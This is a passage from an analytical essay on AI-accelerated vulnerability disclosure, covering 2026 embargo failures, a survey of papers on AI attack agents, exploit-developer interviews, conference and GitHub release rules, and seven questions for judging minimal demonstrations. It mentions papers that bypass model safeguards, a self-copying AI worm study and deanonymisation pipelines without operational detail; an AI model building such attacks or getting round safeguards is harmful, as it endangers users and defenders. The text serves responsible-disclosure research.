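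Madhavapeddy then tried it himself, using DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable refused the task. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his finding that his agents could locate the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He already knew the answer, which must have made it easier to write a useful hint and recognise a correct result. It would help to know how often the same agents find the flaw with no hint, or with a hint from somebody who knows only the rumour.

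### The broken embargoes of 2026

Coordinated disclosure often includes an embargo, a period when everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to keep it secret while they prepare the fix. Several embargoes failed in 2026, and people have blamed AI for most of these failures, sometimes with little evidence.

The disclosure of the Linux flaw known as Copy Fail did not break an embargo, but it led to another disclosure that did. A researcher on the Xint Code team worked out which part of the kernel to examine, and an AI scan then found the flaw in about an hour. In late April the team published a short script that gave an ordinary user full control of almost any Linux system released since 2017. Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days, according to The Decoder. AI sped up the discovery, but the attackers didn't need AI to build an exploit because the script was already public.

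Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, saw that the fixes for Copy Fail were not enough and found the related flaws now called Dirty Frag. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) explains that Kim followed the usual Linux practice by posting a fix publicly, as if it were an ordinary repair, and telling only a closed list of people why it mattered. The embargo was supposed to last five days, but someone else published the details within hours.

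Accounts differ on how that person knew. According to jefftk, they noticed the public fix and understood its significance. The Decoder, following Anand, reports that they had found the same kind of flaw independently. A more discreet fix could have kept them from noticing it, but not from finding the flaw on their own. Kim then published a working exploit himself, "because the embargo has now been broken" (quoted in Jericho 2026, *vulnerability embargos are dead*). No Linux distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. It is unclear whether the attackers used Kim's exploit or the earlier details. Jericho thinks so many companies depend on the kernel that a fully coordinated release is impossible, which was true before AI.

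The PHP leak in October was partly a failure of communication. The consultant who first posted the flaws' CVE numbers on Hacker News apologised afterwards and said a contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026). The numbers contained no technical information. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of the next day, in Coordinated Universal Time:

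- **20 October, about 15:00.** The CVE numbers begin to spread.
- **19:30.** PHP's maintainers announce that fixes are coming, and bring the release forward from 22 to 21 October.
- **About 20:00.** Calif, the firm that reported the flaws, accidentally publishes a video of its proof of concept. It deletes the video, but copies spread.
- **21 October, 07:41.** Chainguard, a company that supplies secure software packages, releases repaired versions more than six hours early.
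- **14:00.** The official release.

The Foundation believes the video helped people work out the attack. It also criticised Chainguard because attackers could compare the repaired program with the old one while most users still had no fix. Chainguard's head replied that he had consulted other researchers and had made the fix available to everyone, not only his customers. Meanwhile, a researcher had posted what were supposedly the full details and two proofs of concept, although iTnews could not confirm that they worked (*Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, 2026).

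So many clues appeared at once that nobody can say how much Calif's video contributed. In 2019, Sophos also published a video of its BlueKeep exploit without the code, and regarded this as the safe way to warn people. Calif's video may have given away much more than Sophos's, because viewers could combine it with other clues and ask a model to help.

Sophos found no evidence of a successful break-in despite millions of attempted attacks after the leak, according to Cybernews' *PHP’s nightmare is far from over* (2026). Another security company suggested that making the exploit reliable was harder than expected. *ExploitGym* is consistent with this, since its agents failed far more often when ordinary defences were on. The leak also helped defenders a little, because European and British authorities told organisations to prepare before the patch came out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's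 *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026).

Many PHP users could not have installed the patch anyway. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that about 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the maintainers no longer support. The maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not treated it as urgent. Calif's exploit, developed with the help of an OpenAI model, showed that the problem was urgent. This is a good example of the benefit that supporters of working exploits describe, and Calif had provided it privately.

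### Two conclusions from the same facts

Anand concludes from cases like these that long embargoes protect nobody. If ten honest people report the same flaw, some dishonest ones have probably found it too, so owners should repair serious flaws immediately and researchers should give them less time before publishing. The same facts also support more caution about what researchers publish, though someone could use them to argue that withholding an exploit is pointless. If a model can turn a crash or a rumour into an attack, researchers need to be careful even with a bare proof of concept, which used to be safe to publish.

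A hypothetical example shows when each conclusion is right. It gives the hours a criminal would need to find a flaw and build an exploit, with and without a published crash that reveals the flaw's location.

| | Discovering | Building | Total without the crash | Total with the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| AI speeds up building only | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| AI speeds up both | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

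The criminal in the earlier example will spend at most 40 hours. Before AI, this criminal could not have carried out the attack even with the published crash. If AI speeds up only building the attack, the criminal can carry it out only with the published crash. If AI also speeds up finding the crash, the criminal can manage without the published one, and withholding it achieves little.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about discovery, and different flaws belong in different rows. The online shop's flaw belongs in the last row, since 11 people found it in six weeks. Copy Fail is harder to place. The scan took only an hour, but the flaw had survived for nine years and a specialist had to choose where to look. Madhavapeddy's experience belongs in the middle row if his agents needed the hint. To check which row applies, a researcher could ask a general agent several times to find the flaw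 without a hint. If it succeeds easily, criminals can probably find the flaw too.

It also matters whether a fix is already public. Attackers can work from a public patch, so withholding a simple exploit may now give users only hours more to install the fix, where it once gave them days or weeks. *ExploitGym* suggests that harder exploits still take most attackers much longer to develop. Before a fix is released, the flaw's location may be the most valuable information a researcher has, and a vague announcement or an ordinary-looking repair can reveal it.

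Telling owners to repair everything immediately only helps if they can. Willison reports that the maintainer of rclone, a free program for copying files to online storage, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and over 40 in one month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. PentesterLab (2026) argues more hopefully that AI helps maintainers review and repair code every week, breaking exploits before attackers can use them. That may be true of projects with enough staff and users who update promptly, but not of most PHP installations.

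Nearly all of this evidence concerns software flaws, so Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies to it as well. When an attack has no fix, as with deanonymisation, there is no patch to wait for, so withholding the attack can only keep it from people who can't rebuild it. Coding agents may be making that group smaller. Lermen and colleagues' decision to withhold their code protects people only as long as it takes some skill to turn the paper into a program. None of these studies tested how quickly an agent could do that for someone who can't program.

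## How to judge whether a demonstration is minimal enough to publish

Researchers have to decide what to release before anyone knows how much it will help attackers. Happe and Cito's *Recognition Without Mitigation* examines how researchers have handled this by reviewing what 54 papers on attack agents report about ethics and release.

### What 54 papers on attack agents released

All the papers date from 2023 to 2026 and present a working agent as their main contribution. Happe and Cito found 35 of them by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, and 19 more by following citations of two early papers. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and tools that write exploits without carrying out a wider attack.

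Happe and Cito drew eleven points from the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe scored each paper on these points and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Most points had three possible scores, depending on whether the paper addressed the matter explicitly, partly or not at all. Two language models then scored the papers as a check, and both researchers reviewed every conflicting score.

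Thirty-one papers (57%) acknowledged that criminals could misuse the agent. Only eight (15%) reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access to the agent or telling defenders how to resist AI attackers. The count rises to 17 if generic advice about securing computers is included.

| What the authors released | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 21 | 39% |
| Attack prompts, but not the full code | 6 | 11% |
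| Nothing, or restricted access, for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| The paper doesn't say | 23 | 43% |

Happe and Cito thought attackers could directly abuse the code or prompts that came with 27 of the papers. They describe these as "50% of released prototypes", but 27 is half of all the papers, including those that released nothing. They also judged the agents from the papers alone, so some of the code may not work well for anyone except its authors.

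The 23 papers that don't mention release are hard to interpret, because their authors may have been cautious or may never have tidied up the code. Even when Happe and Cito counted all 23 as cautious, along with every paper that gave generic advice, 16 of the 54 papers had no measure against misuse.

Papers that released code or prompts acknowledged dual use more often (19 of 27) than papers that released neither (12 of 27), perhaps because authors who release an agent feel more need to discuss its misuse. Almost all the papers (91%) described precautions such as isolated test machines or human approval of commands, but these protect the experiment, and anyone who downloads the agent can remove them. Only two papers warned that better models would make their agent more dangerous.

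Nine papers describe bypassing a model's safeguards, and none mentions reporting this to the model's developer. Happe and Cito trace the habit to the two early papers, one of which they wrote.

The survey shows that authors seldom limit what they release, but none of the eleven points covers whether they built an agent more capable than the research required.

### Sixteen exploit developers

Al Alsadi and colleagues asked exploit developers more directly when an exploit is finished. They presented their interview study in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading academic security conference. The 16 participants, all men, came from five continents and included penetration testers, consultants and independent researchers. Each had built at least one exploit from start to finish. Most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Where possible, the team checked participants' claims against public records or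 watched them demonstrate their work. Two researchers independently coded every transcript. Participants' opinions differed widely, but the sample is too small to show how common any of them is.

Al Alsadi and colleagues found a continuum from a simple crash to a fully automated weapon. Developers placed the finished "proof of concept" at different points along it. One said it was purely a demonstration to get things fixed. Another accepted only automated code that anyone could run with the same result. A third developer's ideal was a tool that takes complete control of a system once the user types in its address, which is a weaponised exploit in the narrow sense.

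Pride in their work leads some developers to build more dangerous exploits. One said that "the most fun is to write a weaponized Proof of Concept". Al Alsadi and colleagues call this *motivational ambivalence*, because the same satisfaction also makes developers thorough. A developer's feeling that an exploit is finished is therefore a poor guide to when to stop.

Many participants separated building an exploit from publishing it. One developer who enjoyed weaponised exploits kept them private for a year or two. Another gave users months to install a patch before publishing. A third rarely gave his full code even to vendors, because he had heard of code appearing online days after somebody submitted it. One participant had helped make a full exploit that fell into the wrong hands and harmed several organisations, and he distanced himself from such work afterwards.

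A skilled reader can also turn a modest finding into a stronger attack. One developer told an online community about a limited flaw in a Microsoft website. By his account, another member built on it and took the servers down for two or three minutes.

Al Alsadi and colleagues recommend graduated disclosure, in which developers can delay publication or release only part of an exploit, depending on the case. They want legal protection for researchers to depend on intent and choice of target rather than the tool's sophistication, but they want platforms that host exploits to restrict sharing according to sophistication. These recommendations are compatible because the law can allow researchers to build a sophisticated exploit while platforms limit who can download it.

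### Rules at two conferences

For its 2026 symposium, USENIX required every paper to include an appendix on ethics. Authors had to identify everyone the work might affect, describe the possible harms and what they had done to reduce them, and explain why they had decided to publish. The call for the 2027 symposium no longer requires an ethics section but "strongly" encourages one. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject it on those grounds.

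The 2027 call refers authors to the 2026 guidelines, under which they should report a flaw as soon as they find it, and before they submit the paper, unless they have convincing reasons to wait. The guidelines also state that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. Their closest equivalent to a rule about minimal demonstrations is the advice that researchers who test live services consider scaling the experiment down. This protects the service and its users during the test, but a small, careful experiment can still produce a powerful tool.

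The rules on sharing code are stricter than those on ethics. In 2027 authors must still say how others can get their code and data, or explain why they can't. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep material from the public. The 2026 exception was narrower, covering attack methods that criminals might use before defences were in place. It is unclear how that exception would apply to deanonymisation, where no complete defence is coming. USENIX's 2026 instructions on research materials said that authors might have to withhold exploits for unpatched flaws, but that it would reject papers that withheld material without a satisfactory reason. The sharing rules therefore require authors to justify withholding an attack agent, but not releasing one.

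The 2027 call also asks authors to give reviewers confidential access, if at all possible, to material they won't make public. This could solve part of the problem with redacted papers, since a reviewer could run the withheld agent and check the result. A reviewer could also test whether a simpler agent would have been enough. But USENIX lets authors post their papers online during the review, so the attack may be public before a reviewer has looked at it.

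Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much. An agent that attacks only isolated laboratory machines, using known techniques, usually requires neither an ethics-board review nor a flaw report. Its authors can meet most of the remaining requirements by writing about possible harms, even if they do nothing to prevent them. Happe and Cito therefore propose a checklist that adds several duties to the conferences' requirements. Authors would explain how better models might change the risks, report bypassed safeguards to the model's developer, and advise defenders on how to resist the agent.

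The code of ethics for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, says that authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users agree to a code of conduct (NeurIPS, 2026). A criminal could agree to such a code and still misuse the model. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. That helps with an ordinary flaw, but Friendly Fire, the attack on AI security reviewers, fell outside both companies' disclosure policies.

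The NeurIPS code also prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". NeurIPS presumably means this narrowly, because the same code includes guidance on publishing security flaws responsibly, but the literal wording could exclude a great deal of attack research. NeurIPS also asks authors to give enough information for others to reproduce their results, but gives no guidance for cases where that information would let a stranger repeat the attack.

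### GitHub and the ProxyLogon exploit

Conference rules don't apply to people who never submit a paper, such as the developers of ARTEX and Exploitarium. They published on GitHub, so GitHub's policy matters more in these cases.

GitHub rewrote that policy after a dispute in March 2021. A researcher had uploaded a proof of concept for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. According to The Hacker News (2021), Microsoft had disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored groups were using the flaws to break into servers worldwide. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code. TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform* reports that many people alleged it had acted on Microsoft's behalf. GitHub replied that its rules did not allow proofs of concept for flaws that attackers were currently exploiting.

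The following month, GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) proposed distinguishing "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code in support of security research". After a public discussion, GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced that the new policy explicitly permitted dual-use material. The Hacker News reported that GitHub would not take an exploit down unless attackers had used the repository or code directly in an active campaign. Under that rule, the ProxyLogon code might well have stayed online.

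GitHub's current policy still forbids using the platform in direct support of unlawful attacks, for example to deliver malicious programs or manage command-and-control servers. This ban covers what people do with GitHub itself, so it doesn't appear to apply to publishing software that runs such servers elsewhere, as ARTEX's developer did.

None of these USENIX, NeurIPS or GitHub rules limits the effort that goes into an attack. A limit would be hard to enforce, since nobody can check how many hours an author worked. It would also penalise researchers who make an attack stronger to test a defence properly.

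### Seven questions

A more useful test must cover what the attack is for, what it contains and who will receive it. The seven questions below draw on published rules and research practice. Any question that goes further than its source is marked as a synthesis.

1. *Would a weaker version prove the same claim?* Guan and colleagues gave the Toronto worm only the features they needed to answer their research question. Applying this to every kind of attack is a synthesis.
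2. *Does any part serve only an attacker?* Guan and colleagues left out concealment for this reason. Adding persistence, targeting and scale to the list is a synthesis, based on what distinguishes a weaponised exploit from a proof of concept.
3. *How much uplift do the released materials give?* Shevlane and Dafoe's work on what attackers would have known anyway is the basis for this question.
4. *Can anyone fix the flaw, and have they had time?* This combines Carlini's patchability rule with the USENIX guidelines on disclosure.
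5. *Was the test contained, and did the owners of the systems consent?* The USENIX guidelines cover tests on live systems, and Happe and Cito extend the concern to any agent that can reach the public internet.
6. *Is the tool general, or does it work on only one flaw?* Happe, Cito and Wachter explain why the difference matters for disclosure. Using it to decide how much to release is a synthesis.
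7. *Who gets the code?* Guan and colleagues plan to give vetted researchers access to the worm, and Al Alsadi and colleagues recommend graduated sharing.

Whether a weaker demonstration would be enough depends on the claim. A crash is enough to show that a flaw is real. To show that the flaw gives an attacker control, a researcher needs an exploit that works on a test machine. To show how many people a method puts at risk, a researcher has to attack many targets and count the successes, which usually means automating the attack. To find unnecessary parts, a researcher can remove one part at a time, repeat the test, and leave out any part whose removal doesn't change the conclusion. The deanonymisation pipeline would still need its later stages, because the search stage alone found far fewer people.

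An author can make a stronger attack seem necessary by making a bigger claim, so it helps to ask whether the bigger claim would change anyone's decisions. The worm meets this condition because it tested an assumption behind much of AI policy. A reliable exploit usually doesn't if the vendor has already agreed to fix the flaw.

Someone outside the project should also judge whether the demonstration is minimal enough. The interviews suggest that developers can enjoy making an exploit more powerful for its own sake, and the USENIX guidelines tell authors to ask how someone not involved in the research would judge it.

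*Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) rates how feasible it would be to misuse a piece of research by how accessible the materials are, how clear the procedure is, and how much computing power, skill, time and money the misuse would take. These criteria are useful for judging uplift, but a single rating describes how easy the attack is for somebody who has the materials. To estimate uplift, a researcher needs to apply the criteria twice, once with the publication and once without it, and compare the results.

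Language models may not be reliable enough to do the rating. Hashemi and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 propose misuses of 51 papers on language technology, then rate their own and each other's proposals from 1 to 5. The three models gave similar ratings for harmfulness, but Gemini rated feasibility lower than the others did. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that people need to make these judgements. Newer models may agree more closely, but their shared ratings could still be wrong.

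The time allowed for fixing a flaw should be counted from when users can install a fix, not from when a maintainer writes one. By that measure, Bikini's libssh2 exploit was released too early, even though the maintainers had accepted a patch.

Containment can also be weaker than it looks. Happe and Cito identified nine papers that might have needed an ethics review but didn't mention one. In four of the nine, the attacks targeted practice systems over the public internet. These systems exist for people to attack, but an agent that makes a mistake could reach someone else's computer instead.

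### The questions applied to four cases

| Question | File-by-file bug search | Deanonymisation pipeline | Toronto worm | Exploitarium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a weaker version prove the claim? | No, it was already a short script | Not if the aim is to measure the risk at scale | No, the simple version failed | Probably, for many of the flaws |
| Does any part serve only an attacker? | Not in the script | Hard to separate, since the measurement is itself the attack | Concealment left out; self-copying was the subject of the study | Unclear; the libssh2 exploit needed adapting to each target |
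| How much uplift do the released materials give? | Little from the method, much from any unpatched flaw | Some to programmers, little to others | Some, from an outline and the news that it works | Much, until users have a patch |
| Can anyone fix it, and have they had time? | Yes, and maintainers received reports first | No, for posts already online | The individual weaknesses, yes; the method, no | Usually yes, but Bikini gave no notice |
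| Was it contained and consented to? | Yes, using source code and a test copy | Partly, using real people's posts | Yes, on the team's isolated network | Apparently tested locally |
| Is it general? | The method is; the flaws are not | Yes | Yes | No, each exploit has its own target |
| Who gets the code? | Anyone can copy the method; maintainers get the flaws | Only the researchers | Only the researchers, with vetted access planned | Everyone |

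The bug search does well on these questions as long as the researcher publishes the method and reports the flaws privately. Even then, good answers don't guarantee safety, as the later attacks on Ghost websites showed.

The pipeline is weakest on consent. Matching a forum account to a profile its owner has already linked reveals little, and splitting one account in two reveals nothing about who owns it. But the researchers also tried to identify the scientists in Anthropic's interviews, who had not made their identities public. People who agree to publish a transcript haven't necessarily agreed to be identified. The results are still worth publishing because they show people how exposed they are, but there is a strong case for withholding the code.

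The worm would be dangerous to release in full because it is general and no single patch can stop it. The publication is defensible mostly because of the answer in the final row of the table. If someone had built the same worm, tested it just as carefully and then put it on GitHub, most of the other answers would be the same.

Exploitarium's exploits, by contrast, are specific, and most of the flaws have an owner who could repair them, so coordinated disclosure would have suited them well. Bikini caused most of the risk by publishing to everyone without notice. Reporting the flaws privately and publishing the same exploits a few months later would have served the stated aim of drawing people into the field almost as well.

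### When the answers conflict

One bad answer can outweigh several good ones. Exploitarium's exploits are specific and Bikini apparently tested them locally, but neither fact makes up for the lack of warning. Hashemi and colleagues' ratings have a similar problem because the overall score is the mean of harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. A very harmful proposal can therefore get a moderate score if it is badly designed.

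It makes more sense to ask the questions in the order the researcher has to act. This ordering is again a synthesis. Containment and consent come before the experiment, because no later decision can undo harm to somebody else's system. Reporting a fixable flaw comes before publication. The remaining questions help the researcher decide how strong the attack needs to be and how much of it to release.

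Making an attack weaker can conflict with getting a reliable result, as it did with the worm. Researchers can keep a demonstration minimal by limiting what they build or what they release, and they can limit one without limiting the other. Demonstrating the worm's danger took a lot of engineering, but readers could understand that danger without the code.

Leaving out the parts that serve only an attacker is harder when those parts are the subject of the research. Testing whether security software can catch an AI worm requires worms that try to hide. Guan and colleagues couldn't test this because they had left concealment out. A laboratory may have a good reason to build such a component, but that doesn't justify releasing it.

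When nobody can fix a weakness, the need to warn people conflicts with the need to keep the method from attackers. Researchers can often meet both needs by publishing the warning without the tool, as the deanonymisation team did. This doesn't work for an attack that fits in a sentence, because any useful description gives it away. If such an attack were new and had no fix, the researcher would have to choose between publishing it and telling almost nobody.

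Containment can also limit what an experiment proves about real companies, as the worm's undefended test network did. Testing on a company's own systems, with its consent, would give a more realistic result, but a mistake would affect its staff and customers. A copy of the company's network, with its usual defences running, would be a reasonable compromise.

### Effort as a test

Engineering effort is a poor test of whether a demonstration is minimal enough to publish. It would make the worm and the pipeline look the least acceptable of the four cases, even though the researchers withheld the code. Exploitarium would look better than either, although it gave everyone working exploits for unpatched software. Nobody has published the hours behind all four cases, but the worm and the pipeline plainly took more engineering than Carlini's script. Exploitarium probably falls in between, since one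 person used a model to find flaws and wrote most of the exploits by hand.

Effort sorts the cases badly because it describes what the researchers built, while uplift depends on what they released. If a reader would need *E* hours to develop the attack alone, and the published material does a fraction *ρ* of that work, then

*U* = *ρE*

Suppose a worm would take 2,000 hours to develop, and a redacted paper about it saves an attacker 5% of that time, or 100 hours. Suppose also that an exploit for one unpatched flaw would take 150 hours, and the published code saves 95% of that time, or 142.5 hours. The exploit is the smaller project, but publishing it helps the attacker more. It also helps people who lack the time or skill to write an exploit themselves. These figures are invented, but a redacted worm and an unredacted exploit could easily compare in this way.

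Effort is more informative when researchers plan to release everything. The fraction *ρ* is then close to 1 for every project, so the attacks that would take a reader longest to develop give the most uplift. If all four cases had come with complete code, the worm would have been among the most worrying, and a test based on effort would have ranked it correctly. A large project is therefore a good reason to arrange an outside review before anyone has promised to publish the code.

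Even then, the relevant effort is what a reader would save, not what the author put in. Coding agents can widen the gap between the two. A researcher who has a model write much of a scaffold may do little work, but a reader without the same model or the same skill in directing it could still save a great deal of work by downloading the result.
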